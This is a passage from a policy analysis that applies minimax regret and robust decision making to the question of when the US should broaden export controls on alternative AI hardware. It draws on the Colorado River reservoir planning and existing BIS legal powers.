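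Menu dependence is more serious when someone can exploit it. Anderson and Zachary prove that if an option has the lowest cost in at least one scenario, adding a suitably designed second option can make the first one win. With *k* back at 20, an official who wanted to wait could put forward a proposal said to gain 170 without a surprise and cost 201 with one. The largest regrets would then be 170 for waiting, 171 for the new proposal, 172 for preparing and 190 for broadening, so waiting would win. Anderson and Zachary also show that a continuous rule based on regret can avoid menu dependence only if it amounts to minimising expected cost under some set of probabilities. A regulator using minimax regret should therefore settle which options are feasible before anyone calculates the regrets.

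### Widening controls by degrees

Minimax regret often favours mixing options when possible. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) considers a planner who must choose between two medical treatments without knowing which is better. Giving everyone the same treatment risks a large error, while dividing patients between the two guarantees some error but limits its size.

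Suppose the regulator could widen controls by degrees, with costs and protection in proportion, and had no option to prepare. If it broadens a share *x* of the controls, its regret is 20*x* if no surprise comes and 170(1 − *x*) if one does. The larger of these is as small as possible when they are equal:

*x* = 170 ÷ (170 + 20) = 89%

The regulator would broaden 89% of the controls and wait on the other 11%, with a regret of 17.9 in either state. *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022) gives the general formula, which divides the product of the two options' maximum regrets by their sum. The result is also the most that perfect information could be worth with these two options.

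If the regulator could also prepare, it would do better to bring 71% of the wider rule into force and keep the rest in draft, which would limit its largest regret to 14.9. But if the regulator trusts the 5% estimate, no mixture can have a lower expected cost than the best single option, because a mixture's expected cost is an average of the options' expected costs.

Export controls can be divided in some ways, since a rule can cover some tools, buyers or countries and leave out others. *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) notes that laws or norms of equal treatment may stop a planner from treating similar people differently, but export rules already distinguish between customers and destinations. *Adaptive partial policy innovation* (Manski, 2008) also makes an exception for policies with large fixed costs, which is a minor problem here if drafting the wider rule costs only 2.

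The assumption of proportional protection is much harder to accept. Manski's simple medical case requires that one patient's treatment does not affect another's outcome, but chipmaking tools work together and buyers can switch between suppliers. If broadening 89% of the controls gave only half the protection, the regret after a surprise would be about 93, far worse than the 20 from broadening fully.

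A partial rule could also provide a larger share of the full rule's protection than of its cost if it covered a tool that nobody could replace. If it gave 90% of the protection for a quarter of the cost, its largest regret would be only 5. The case for a partial rule therefore depends on finding such a tool.

The regulator could instead choose at random, with an 89% chance of broadening everything. Its average regret would again be 17.9 in either state, but its actual regret could still be 170, and a minister could hardly defend a decision made by lottery after it went wrong.

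### Accountability and known odds

Public bodies like minimax regret partly because they must answer for their decisions. Anderson and Zachary point out that a clear procedure without probabilities protects planners from suspicions of favouritism, and that Britain's National Grid uses the rule to choose which network projects to start. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026) interprets worst-case regret as the most compensation a policymaker may have to pay. Climate researchers also use the rule. For example, *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) compares policies by their largest regret across many possible futures.

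Savage defended the rule more narrowly. He thought it reasonable when the largest regret from its choice was small, serious alternatives had much larger ones, and the states producing those larger regrets were not nearly incredible. A person could then reply to any critic that the choice could not turn out much worse than the alternatives. Broadening roughly meets these conditions. Its largest regret is 20, compared with 52 and 170 for the alternatives, and a 5% chance is far from incredible.

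Critics reply that the rule wastes information. *The Scenario Culture* (2019) objects to the seemingly deliberate avoidance of probabilities, and to a method that builds in decision makers' concern for their own reputations. Savage later turned against the rule too, and his 1972 preface lists minimax rules among the ill-founded devices of statistics. At a 5% probability, broadening has an expected cost 14.5 higher than preparing, which is a large increase to accept for reducing the largest regret from 52 to 20. Preparing has the lower expected cost at any probability below 25.7%, so the regulator can reject that trade-off without knowing the exact probability.

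Savage also suggested a version for groups whose members disagree about the odds. Each member works out how much worse each option's expected cost is than that of the option they think best. The group then picks the option whose largest such shortfall, in any member's opinion, is smallest. Suppose three advisers put the probability of a surprise at 1%, 5% and 30%:

| Option | Shortfall at 1% | Shortfall at 5% | Shortfall at 30% | Largest |
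|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broaden now | 18.1 | 14.5 | 0 | 18.1 |
| Prepare | 0.8 | 0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Wait | 0 | 4.0 | 37.0 | 37.0 |

The group should prepare, although only one of the three advisers considers it the best option. This version of the rule suits the hardware decision better than the original because it uses the advisers' beliefs without requiring them to agree. Savage admitted that it was "flagrantly undemocratic", since an opinion has the same influence however many people hold it. He also admitted that members might lie about their probabilities to get their way. If the third adviser claimed 60% instead of 30%, the shortfall for preparing would rise to 24, and the group would broaden now.

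## Robust decision making: testing a policy against many futures

The advisers in Savage's group disagreed only about the probability of a surprise. Real advisers would also disagree about what premature controls cost and how much damage a late response would do. When the parties cannot agree on the model or the probabilities, they face deep uncertainty. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of the US research institute RAND set out a method for such cases, robust decision making (RDM), in a 2003 book. Analysts run each policy through hundreds or thousands of possible futures and look for one that does reasonably well in most of them. In *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, Lempert (2019) describes the aim as better decisions rather than better predictions.

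In a small version of the test on the worked example, preparing is the best or nearly the best option in 22 of 27 futures. In three of the other five, it would be a very serious mistake.

### The steps

Mogensen and Thorstad (2020), in *Tough enough?*, explain the method to fellow philosophers through a study that David Robalino and Lempert published in 2000. The study examined whether governments should subsidise energy-efficient technology as well as taxing carbon, and it went roughly as follows:

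1. Frame the choice. The analysts compared a tax, a subsidy and a combination of the two, using a simulated economy in which many different energy users make decisions that affect one another.
2. Generate the futures. The analysts knew many of the model's inputs only within a range, such as how strongly energy costs affect growth. A search algorithm picked 1,611 combinations of values to stand in for the full range, and the analysts then varied the five inputs that mattered most.
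3. Measure regret. In each future, they compared each policy with the best policy for that future.
4. Find the conditions in which a policy fails. A tax alone could do worse than the combination if energy users had varied preferences and either learned about new technologies by adopting them or made those technologies more productive by using them widely.
5. Revise and repeat. Analysts search the full range of inputs for counterexamples, use them to improve the policies or the set of futures, and run the test again.

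In the fourth step, scenario discovery, a computer finds the futures in which the plan fails, and the analysts then identify the conditions those futures share. In ordinary scenario planning, by contrast, people first write two or three stories about the future and then test a plan against them.

Lempert, Popper and Bankes call a policy robust if its regret is small over a wide range of futures. They do not specify how small, so decision makers have to set that limit themselves. The developers of robust decision making also accept that expected-value calculations are better when people know the risks well. Their method produces a short list of trade-offs for decision makers to consider, and they do not claim that it identifies the best policy.

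### A test on the Colorado River

The US government used these methods to plan how to run Lake Powell and Lake Mead, the two main reservoirs on the Colorado River, which supplies about 40 million people. The rules for the reservoirs were due to expire in 2026. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Final Environmental Impact Statement* (2026) compares ways of running the reservoirs across 400 possible futures for the river's flow. The bureau first tried the approach with RAND in a 2012 study. The bureau explains that its earlier forecasts of risk had not conveyed the real danger, which contributed to weak protection against the drought that began in 2000.

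The Bureau of Reclamation's *DMDU Overview and Approach* (2026), an appendix to the January draft, describes the design. DMDU stands for decision making under deep uncertainty, the family of methods that includes RDM. The bureau ran 1,200 simulations for each plan, pairing each of the 400 flow sequences with three sets of starting reservoir levels. It measured robustness as the share of futures in which a plan met a stated goal.

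One goal in the final study was to keep Lake Powell above 3,500 feet in every month from 2027 to 2039. That leaves a small margin above 3,490 feet, below which the dam cannot generate power and may not release water reliably. Plans that protect the reservoirs generally do so by delivering less water to users downstream:

| Plan | Largest planned cut in yearly deliveries (million acre-feet) | Futures in which Lake Powell stays above 3,500 feet |
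|---|---|---|
| No action | 0.6 | 4% |
| Basic coordination | 1.48 | 19% |
| Supply driven | 2.1 | 35% |
| Preferred plan | 3.6 | 58% |
| Enhanced coordination | 3.0 | 81% |
| Maximum flexibility | 4.0 | 94% |

The preferred plan scores lower than enhanced coordination despite its larger maximum cut, partly because it releases more water from Lake Powell. Its 58% score is the share of the chosen futures in which it succeeds, and the bureau does not present it as a probability of success.

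The bureau then used an algorithm to find the river conditions in which each plan fails. Under the supply-driven plan, Lake Powell would probably fall below 3,500 feet at least once by 2036 if the river's natural flow averaged 12.5 million acre-feet a year or less. For the preferred plan, the threshold is 10.1 million. The driest ten years on record, from 2012 to 2021, averaged 11.8 million, so a repeat of that drought would probably push the lake below 3,500 feet under the first plan but not the second. No plan did well in the driest futures. Even under the three most protective plans, Lake Mead fell below its own safety margin in about half the months or more.

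In August 2026 the government adopted the preferred plan. The Department of the Interior's *Record of Decision* (2026) sets broad limits for ten years, within which the department expects to issue new operating rules every two years. The seven states that share the river had failed to agree on a plan after four years of consultation. This was disappointing for a method meant to help opposing parties find policies they can all accept. But the states were arguing partly about who should bear the cuts, and testing more futures cannot settle that.

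Some experts also objected to the choice of futures. Aspen Journalism's *Colorado River experts say some management options don't go far enough* (2026) reported that, when the draft came out, they thought its flow estimates did not allow for enough future scarcity. By July, the bureau expected the ten years to 2026 to be the driest on record, with flows of about 11.5 million acre-feet a year.

### Twenty-seven futures for hardware controls

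A small version of the test needs only three uncertain numbers, each with three possible values. These are as illustrative as the original figures:

- The probability of a hardware surprise is 1%, 5% or 20%.
- The premature cost, which is the burden of broadening controls now, is 10, 20 or 40.
- The late loss, which is the damage if a surprise comes and the regulator has nothing prepared, is 100, 200 or 1,000.

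This makes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 futures. As before, preparing costs 2 and cuts the late loss to 40% of its full size, while broadening leaves a loss of 10 if a surprise comes. Writing *p* for the probability, *k* for the premature cost and *L* for the late loss, the expected costs are:

- Broaden now: *k* + 10*p*
- Wait: *pL*
- Prepare: 2 + 0.4*pL*

The table gives the results for all 27 futures, with three columns for broadening because only its cost depends on *k*:

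| Probability | Late loss | Wait | Prepare | Broaden, *k* = 10 | Broaden, *k* = 20 | Broaden, *k* = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 1 | 2.4 | 10.1 | 20.1 | 40.1 |
| 1% | 200 | 2 | 2.8 | 10.1 | 20.1 | 40.1 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 10 | 6 | 10.1 | 20.1 | 40.1 |
| 5% | 100 | 5 | 4 | 10.5 | 20.5 | 40.5 |
| 5% | 200 | 10 | 6 | 10.5 | 20.5 | 40.5 |
| 5% | 1,000 | 50 | 22 | 10.5 | 20.5 | 40.5 |
| 20% | 100 | 20 | 10 | 12 | 22 | 42 |
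| 20% | 200 | 40 | 18 | 12 | 22 | 42 |
| 20% | 1,000 | 200 | 82 | 12 | 22 | 42 |

Regret in this test is a gap in expected cost, as in Savage's version for groups. If the regulator counts a gap of up to 2 as good enough, the options compare as follows:

| Option | Futures in which it is best | Futures in which it is within 2 of the best | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 15 | 22 | 70 |
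| Wait | 6 | 9 | 188 |
| Broaden now | 6 | 7 | 39.1 |

Preparing does well in the most futures, but broadening has the smallest worst-case regret. A regulator using minimax regret would therefore broaden, even though broadening comes within 2 of the best option in only seven of these futures.

That worst-case result depends on three futures, the ones with a 20% probability and a late loss of 1,000. Without them, the largest regret from preparing would be 11.5, compared with 39.1 for broadening and 39.5 for waiting. Mogensen and Thorstad object to several standard decision rules because one or two extreme views can determine the choice in this way, however many moderate views support another option.

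The limit of 2 slightly favours preparing, because preparing costs 2 and so can never be more than 2 worse than waiting. Preparing would still lead with a limit of 1, passing in 18 futures against 9 for waiting and 6 for broadening. A regulator that mainly wanted to avoid large errors might set the limit at 40. Broadening would then pass in all 27 futures, preparing in 25 and waiting in 24.

### Where preparing fails

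Preparing misses the limit of 2 in five futures:

| Probability | Premature cost | Late loss | Regret from preparing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10 | 1,000 | 70 |
| 20% | 20 | 1,000 | 60 |
| 20% | 40 | 1,000 | 40 |
| 5% | 10 | 1,000 | 11.5 |
| 20% | 10 | 200 | 6 |

The failures are mainly in futures with a late loss of 1,000 and a probability of 5% or more. That description fits six futures, four of which are failures, and misses the fifth and mildest failure. Requiring a probability of 20% would make the description more accurate, since all three matching futures are failures, but it would miss two of the five failures. Analysts who use scenario discovery face the same trade-off between coverage, the share of failures that a description captures, and density, the share of matching futures that are failures.

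This example is simple enough to solve exactly. Preparing misses the limit when broadening is cheaper by more than 2:

2 + 0.4*pL* − (*k* + 10*p*) > 2, or *p*(0.4*L* − 10) > *k*

Preparing fails when the value of the extra protection from broadening, multiplied by the probability of needing it, exceeds the burden of premature controls. A simulation with thousands of futures rarely gives a formula this simple, so analysts use computers to search for the conditions under which a policy fails.

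The late loss has a large effect on when broadening becomes the better choice. The table shows the probability above which broadening has a lower expected cost than preparing:

| Premature cost | Late loss of 100 | Late loss of 200 | Late loss of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26.7% | 11.4% | 2.1% |
| 20 | 60.0% | 25.7% | 4.6% |
| 40 | Never | 54.3% | 9.7% |

At the original premature cost of 20, raising the late loss from 200 to 1,000 lowers the threshold from 25.7% to 4.6%. The assumed probability of 5% is then just high enough to justify broadening. Research on how much damage a late response would do could therefore be more useful than a better forecast of photonics. If the regulator learned that the late loss was at most 200, preparing would be within 2 of the best option in 17 of the remaining 18 futures and within 6 in the other.

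### Revising the options

The next step is to look for a policy that does better where preparing fails. One candidate is broadening with a repeal clause, which here recovers half of the premature cost if no surprise comes. Its expected cost is:

*k*/2 + *p*(*k*/2 + 10)

Adding this option changes the results:

| Option | Futures within 2 of the best | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 20 | 74 |
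| Broaden with a repeal clause | 12 | 19.3 |

The repeal clause halves broadening's largest regret and makes broadening good enough in five more futures. Preparing is still good enough in more futures than broadening, but its worst case is much worse. The regulator must decide whether it matters more to do well enough in most futures or to avoid the worst outcomes. A further round might test a policy that starts with preparing and switches to broadening if evidence of a severe surprise builds up.

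The results for preparing worsened in the second round because of menu dependence, a problem that can arise with minimax regret. It matters more in RDM because the method encourages people to keep proposing new options.

### What counts as good enough

Mogensen and Thorstad treat choosing a policy as an election in which each future has a vote. They apply this to futures that differ in their probabilities, but the analogy also fits the 27-future test. Counting how often an option is best is like plurality voting, and counting how often it is good enough is like approval voting, in which people may vote for every candidate they find acceptable. Choosing the option that is good enough in the most futures is called robust satisficing.

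An advantage of approval voting is that similar options do not take votes from each other. In Mogensen and Thorstad's example, 60% of voters prefer a policy that combines a carbon tax with a subsidy, and 40% prefer a tax alone. If there are two versions of the combined policy, its supporters may split 30% to 30%, and the tax wins. In the hardware test, if three almost identical drafts of a wider rule split the 15 first places for preparing equally, they would have five each, and waiting and broadening, with six each, would appear to be ahead. In most futures where one draft earns approval, all three would, so the approval count would hardly change.

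This protection is complete only if the standard for "good enough" does not depend on the other options. Mogensen and Thorstad therefore argue for a fixed limit instead of the limit on regret that RDM analysts usually choose. Suppose the regulator will accept any expected cost up to 25. Preparing then passes in 24 futures, waiting and broadening each pass in 18, and no new proposal can change those counts.

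Lempert, Popper and Bankes prefer regret because officials want choices that will not look foolish in hindsight compared with the alternatives. Mogensen and Thorstad reply that avoiding arbitrary reversals matters more, especially when the danger is a catastrophe. If the planet became uninhabitable, people would still call it a catastrophe after learning that no policy could have prevented it, even though regret in the technical sense would be zero.

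If the limit is fixed, the regulator still has to decide where to set it. With a limit of 45, broadening passes in all 27 futures, preparing in 24 and waiting in 21. The regulator also needs a rule for choosing among acceptable policies, or it might pick one that costs more than another in every future. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest treating robust satisficing as a minimum requirement, so that the regulator can still reject such a policy on other grounds.

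### Whether choosing futures smuggles in probabilities

Critics' more basic objection is that counting futures brings back the probabilities RDM is supposed to avoid. Preparing's 22 out of 27 is impressive only if each future deserves about the same weight, and equal weights look very much like equal probabilities.

Savage made the related argument that people who are unsure which probability is right can still get a single figure by assigning a probability to each candidate and taking the weighted average. With equal weights, the three probabilities in the test average (1 + 5 + 20) ÷ 3 = 8.7%, so a regulator that refused to assume a 5% chance of a surprise may have assumed an 8.7% chance without noticing. Averaging over all 27 futures gives an expected cost of 17.0 for preparing, 24.2 for broadening and 37.6 for waiting.

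The choice of futures can also change the result. Suppose the analyst replaces the late loss of 100 with one of 5,000 and changes nothing else. Broadening is then best in 14 futures, preparing in 10 and waiting in 3. Preparing is still within 2 of the best slightly more often, in 15 futures compared with 14, but it no longer has a clear lead.

The test also assumes that the three numbers are unrelated, since it includes every combination of them. That might be wrong if the most damaging surprises are also the least likely. *Can exploratory modeling of water scarcity vulnerabilities and robustness be scenario neutral?*, a study of the Colorado River basin, warns that supposedly neutral tests contain hidden assumptions of this kind, and that these can affect which policies look most robust.

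Mogensen and Thorstad reply on behalf of RDM that probabilities apply to a set of possibilities of which exactly one is true. If the evidence is too weak to support any single probability of a surprise, 1%, 5% and 20% together describe one imprecise opinion. They are not rival guesses at a true figure, so counting them is not the same as assigning probabilities to them.

They are unsure how convincing this reply is. RDM's own developers often describe probabilities as "unknown", which suggests that a correct figure exists. The reply is also less plausible when the futures are possible states of the world, because exactly one of them will be real. It therefore covers only part of the hardware test. There may be no correct probability of a surprise, but premature controls would cost some particular amount, and so would a late response.

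Scenario discovery provides a better defence. The Bureau of Reclamation notes that its flow thresholds do not depend on any one set of futures being the right one. Likewise, the formula for when preparing fails would be the same if the analyst had tested a thousand futures instead of 27. Two advisers who disagree about the probability can both accept the formula and then discuss whether the dangerous conditions are likely enough to worry about. They still have to judge likelihood, but only roughly and for a specific condition.

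### The case for using it at all

The main argument for RDM is that a policy chosen for one best guess may be terrible if that guess is wrong. At the original values of 5%, 20 and 200, preparing is the best option, but its regret rises to 60 if the true values are 20%, 20 and 1,000. The philosopher John Broome, whom Mogensen and Thorstad discuss, thinks policymakers should nonetheless estimate the probabilities as best they can and minimise expected cost.

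RDM and expected cost both favor preparing in the hardware example, so it gives no reason to choose between them. RDM also describes when preparing would fail. An analyst using expected cost could produce the same description by testing how sensitive the answer is to each number, and the break-even probabilities in this example come from such a test. The two approaches disagree more sharply when the evidence cannot support even a rough best estimate.

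There is little evidence that RDM leads to better decisions. Mogensen and Thorstad concluded in 2020 that the method was too new to have a useful track record, since people apply it to policies whose effects take decades to appear. Lempert had listed evaluating its effectiveness as future work. The Colorado decision is a large real-world use, but it will take years to see how the reservoirs fare, and we can't tell from one river whether another method would have done better.

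### Use in AI policy

Researchers have often recommended these methods for AI policy, but nobody appears to have published a full RDM analysis of an AI policy decision. Nordström (2021), in *AI under great uncertainty*, argues that governments deciding how to use AI in public services may not know all the options or all the consequences. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) describes AI regulation as a problem of deep uncertainty and recommends that policymakers have the capacity to act early and scale up their response. Preparing a wider hardware rule would be one way to build that capacity.

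*Rebooting AI Governance* (2023) suggests using the computational tools to find robust policies for AI, and *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI* proposes a shared software model that several think tanks could use. A companion article to the first, *Model based policy analysis under deep uncertainty*, asserts that deep uncertainty makes expected-utility reasoning "virtually useless". The hardware example is evidence against that claim. Expected costs gave useful break-even probabilities without anyone knowing the true probability, and the 27-future test compares expected costs within each future.

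RAND has applied a similar outlook to AI, but with different tools. Girven, a RAND researcher, reported in 2025 that his team had run 52 exercises based on nine imagined AI crises. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises in which 119 officials and experts responded to the accidental release of an AI-generated virus. Such exercises can reveal missing legal powers or confused responsibilities, which a simulation might leave out. But they cover only a handful of futures, and a different group of people may respond differently, so they can't measure how a policy performs across hundreds of cases.

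Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend measures that would keep the United States' later options open and help it avoid disaster whatever course advanced AI takes. This is close to RDM's idea of robustness, though their argument is strategic and does not rest on a large set of simulated futures.

The main obstacle to a full analysis of hardware controls is the lack of a good model. The Bureau of Reclamation had a detailed simulation of its reservoirs and flow records going back to 1906. A comparable model of hardware controls would have to represent how toolmakers, smugglers, allied governments and Chinese researchers respond to each rule, and there is little data to build one with. Running the invented cost table through a million futures instead of 27 would not fix this, because they would all share the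 same assumptions about what preparing and broadening achieve. The most influential of these may be that preparing cuts the late loss to 40%. If it cut the loss only to 80%, preparing would be the single best option in 3 futures instead of 15, and within 2 of the best in 19 instead of 22.

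## Drafted rules and standby legal powers

In the worked example, preparing costs 2 and cuts the loss after a hardware surprise from 200 to 80. Whether a government could achieve that depends on how much of its response it can complete beforehand. The US government already has the legal power to impose new export controls within days. Working out exactly what to control and getting allies to join take much longer, so most of the benefit of preparing would come from starting those early.

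### What a government can do beforehand

Each of the main steps has a cost now and saves something later:

| Step | Main cost now | What it saves after a surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Draft the wider rule | Lawyers' and engineers' time | Time spent writing it and settling disputes between departments |
| Settle technical definitions | Testing hardware that may never matter | Mistakes that let the new hardware through or restrict harmless products |
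| Plan an emergency classification | Getting departments to agree when they would use it | Delay before the first control takes effect |
| Agree terms with allies | Diplomatic effort, and perhaps concessions | Months in which foreign suppliers keep selling |
| Train staff | Salaries for scarce specialists | Time spent hiring, and errors in licensing |

These savings cannot simply be added together. Suppose the loss after a surprise grows in proportion to the delay before controls take effect, and an unprepared government would need six months for drafting and definitions and then nine to bring in allies, or 15 in total. The six months is an invented figure, and the nine is the longest that the US Commerce Secretary, in 2022, expected the Dutch and Japanese talks to take.

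Finishing the draft and definitions beforehand would reduce the delay to nine months and the loss from 200 to 120. The expected cost of preparing would then be 2 + 0.05 × 120 = 8, compared with 6 in the original example and 10 for waiting. To reduce the loss to 80, the government would also have to shorten the talks with allies to six months.

If officials could write the draft during the talks, the response would take nine months with or without one prepared in advance, so a government that prepared only a draft would spend 2 and save nothing. The calculation is too pessimistic in one respect, because US controls could reduce the loss somewhat before any allies joined.

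### Powers that BIS already has

US agencies normally have to publish a proposed rule, invite comments and wait before the final version takes effect. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) from all three requirements (BIS, *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement*, 2022). BIS can therefore issue an interim final rule, which takes effect before it receives any comments.

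The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced both the October 2022 chip controls and the remote access rule of November 2026 this way. According to Morrison Foerster, the remote access rule took effect three days after BIS released the text. If BIS had a finished draft on the day of a hardware surprise, the formal steps would hardly delay the rule.

A letter to a single company can be faster still, because it lets the government impose a licence requirement without writing a general rule. *US AI export crackdown on Anthropic sparks global push for sovereign AI* (Hsiao, 2026) describes a letter that the Commerce Secretary sent to the AI company Anthropic on 12 June 2026. Within about a day, Anthropic had taken its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models offline to comply with a directive to keep foreign nationals from using them, according to *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline*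 (ABC News, 2026). The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026).

That case concerned AI models, but a letter could stop a US photonics company's exports just as quickly. It would bind only the company that received it, so competitors could go on selling until they received letters too. Officials would also need to know which companies to write to. A letter would have little effect on a Chinese manufacturer that used its own tools.

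The third instrument is a temporary classification for emerging technologies that the control list does not yet cover. Its official name is 0Y521, where the Y stands for a letter that shows whether the item is equipment, production equipment, a material, software or technology. BIS proposed it in July 2011 and adopted it nine months later, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* (2012). Under the current procedure, set out in eCFR's *Regional stability*, it works as follows:

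1. The Commerce Department decides, with the agreement of the Defense and State Departments, that an unlisted item offers a significant military or intelligence advantage or that foreign policy reasons justify controlling it.
2. BIS adds the item to a published table. Exporters then need a licence for every country except Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom, and BIS judges each application individually.
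3. The classification lapses after a year unless BIS extends it or moves the item to a permanent entry.
4. BIS can extend it twice, for a year each time, if the United States has proposed the control to the relevant international group.
5. After three years, BIS can extend it only if its head, the Under Secretary for Industry and Security, finds that this is in the national interest.

If the classification lapses, the item usually needs no licence.

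The procedure suits a new kind of photonic processor better than it suits the tools for making one, because it covers only items that are not elsewhere on the list. eCFR's *The Commerce Control List* already has entries for less advanced chipmaking equipment, with much lighter controls, and BIS would probably have to tighten those entries through an interim final rule.

### The control on geospatial software

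BIS used the temporary classification on 6 January 2020 for software that trains a neural network to recognise objects in satellite images and similar data. Export Compliance Daily's *Commerce to Place Export Controls on Geospatial Imagery Software* (2020) reported that BIS thought immediate control was in the national interest. The agency accepted comments until 6 March, two months after the control began. At first, exporters needed a licence to export the software to any country except Canada, according to the Office of Space Commerce's *Comments Requested on New Export Licensing Rule Affecting Imagery Analysis Software*.

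The definition was very narrow. It covered only software that had a graphical interface for marking objects in images, adjusted those examples for scale, colour and rotation, trained a particular type of neural network on them, and then identified objects by matching their rotational patterns. A program that lacked any one of these features fell outside the control. This kept the burden small but made the control easy to avoid by changing a program's design.

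International agreement took much longer than the US rule. Within the first year, the US government proposed the control to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate export controls on weapons and goods with military uses. The group did not formally meet in 2020 because of the pandemic, and its limited talks in 2021 left too little time to discuss the proposal. The Bureau of Industry and Security therefore extended the US control in January 2021 and January 2022.

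In August 2026, the eCFR table still listed 6 January 2023 as the classification's end date, with no extension. Unless BIS moved the software to another entry, the control lapsed after three years. The only other item left in the table, an epoxy that hides components from X-ray imaging, had an end date in 2016.

The pandemic makes this an unusually bad case, but the normal Wassenaar process is slow too. Members must reach consensus, approve changes at a yearly meeting and then put them into national law. The United States adopted the December 2017 changes more than ten months later, through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2017 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2018).

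The times differ greatly between instruments:

| Instrument | Example | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Letter to one company | Anthropic's models, 2026 | About a day |
| Interim final rule | Remote access, 2026 | Three days from release of the text |
| Temporary classification | Geospatial software, 2020 | Immediate on publication |
| Rule with comments beforehand | Creation of the temporary classification, 2011–12 | Nine months from proposal |
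| US adoption of agreed Wassenaar changes | Changes of December 2017 | More than ten months from agreement |

None of these figures includes the work officials did before they published or proposed anything, which a government would try to complete in advance.

A small group of toolmaking countries could probably agree on hardware controls faster than the whole Wassenaar membership. The US rules contain a model for such an agreement. According to the eCFR, certain US licence requirements for foreign-made chipmaking tools do not apply to shipments from countries with equivalent controls, meaning countries that list the same item and apply the same policy to licence applications. Governments could agree in advance to adopt matching controls on photonic tools under the same test, so that they would later only have to decide whether to start them.

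### The old entry for optical and neural computers

The long-standing restrictions on optical and neural computers that Rasser and Wolf mentioned appear in an entry numbered 4A004. It has no minimum performance level. The eCFR gives these definitions:

- In a systolic array computer, the user can dynamically control the flow and modification of data at the level of individual logic gates.
- A neural computer imitates neurons, with hardware that can change the weights and number of its connections on the basis of earlier data.
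- An optical computer uses light to represent data, and its logic elements are based on directly coupled optical devices.

The entry also covers components specially designed for these machines. The entry follows the Wassenaar control lists, which member states first agreed on in 1996 and revise every year. In 2018 the Bureau of Industry and Security moved the three definitions from a general glossary into the entry, but did not change the kinds of computer it covers.

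On a plain reading, the entry does not cover ordinary AI chips. A graphics processor can run a neural network, but it stores the weights as numbers in memory and changes them with software. Google's AI chips do their main calculations in a systolic array, a grid of multipliers through which data move in step. Even these chips seem to fall outside the definition, because the grid is fixed when the chip is made and users cannot redirect data gate by gate.

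The entry covers some alternative hardware but leaves large gaps. A neuromorphic chip that learns by changing its own connections would probably count as a neural computer. One that only runs a network trained elsewhere might not, and Sastry and colleagues thought running trained models was the main use for neuromorphic chips. Analogue chips have no category of their own.

Photonic processors are the hardest to classify. A lawyer could argue that a hybrid such as Lightmatter's hardware or the ACCEL chip is not an optical computer, because electronics do some of the processing between the optical stages. BIS could publish guidance on these hybrids now, which would be one of the easiest ways to prepare. The guidance would also clarify whether BIS could use the temporary classification, which applies only to unlisted items.

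Even a broader definition of these computers would leave out the general-purpose tools for making them.

### Defining hardware by technology or by performance

The neighbouring entry for digital computers uses a performance threshold that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has had to keep raising. The threshold is set in weighted teraflops, a measure of calculations per second adjusted for the type of computer. BIS raised it from 16 to 29 in 2018, and by August 2026 it stood at 70. BIS expected that if the threshold did not rise again the following year, companies would have to file about 600 more licence applications annually.

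A performance threshold therefore becomes too broad as ordinary computers improve. The definitions in 4A004, by contrast, cover a slow laboratory prototype as fully as a machine that could train a leading AI model, but may miss a powerful machine that works slightly differently.

The control list already combines the two methods. A computer that meets one of the definitions in 4A004 and also reaches the performance level for AI computers goes into a stricter category. A draft rule for alternative hardware could do the same, using the technology to identify the product and a performance floor to leave out prototypes. But setting the floor would require a way to measure the performance of hardware that does not use bits.

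How officials rate a photonic processor's precision could determine whether it needs a licence. If a processor performs 400 trillion multiply-and-add operations a second and officials treat its precision as equivalent to 4 bits, its total processing performance is 2 × 400 × 4 = 3,200, below the main threshold of 4,800. If they treat it as equivalent to 8 bits, the score is 6,400. A government could settle the rating beforehand by measuring how closely the outputs of photonic machines match the correct answers, but it would need a laboratory and specialists.

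Officials also need to be able to change the definition quickly. In *Radical Optionality*, Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI recommend leaving such definitions to an agency, which can update them faster than legislators can. They give the example of SB 1047, a California bill passed in 2024 that would have covered only AI models costing more than $100 million to train. A few months after the governor vetoed it, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model, having apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run of the base model behind it. If the bill had become law, legislators would have had to pass another one to change the limit.

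### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock's essay, published in April 2026, makes a general case for preparing to regulate AI before it is clear what regulation is needed. The essay rests on four assumptions:

- There is a real possibility that, within ten years, someone will develop AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.
- Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, what benefits and risks they will bring, or how society should respond.
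- A technology this powerful, with both civilian and military uses, will inevitably need some government oversight.
- Governments need years to build the capacity for that oversight, so they cannot wait until the systems exist.

Most of the measures Winter and Bullock recommend would give governments better information. Companies would report information about their most advanced models, the law would protect staff who reported dangers, and public bodies would test models and share the results. Governments would also hire more experts, set security standards for AI companies and write rules that agencies could adapt. In the United States, Congress would not override state AI laws until it had decided on a federal approach.

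The fourth assumption matters most for hardware. Winter and Bullock argue that recruiting experts, setting up secure testing and designing flexible, lawful powers all take years. They add that a government that waits until the risks are unmistakable will probably miss the best time for a proportionate response. They do not measure how long these preparations take. The four-year delay over remote access to chips fits their claim, although BIS may have delayed for reasons other than a lack of capacity.

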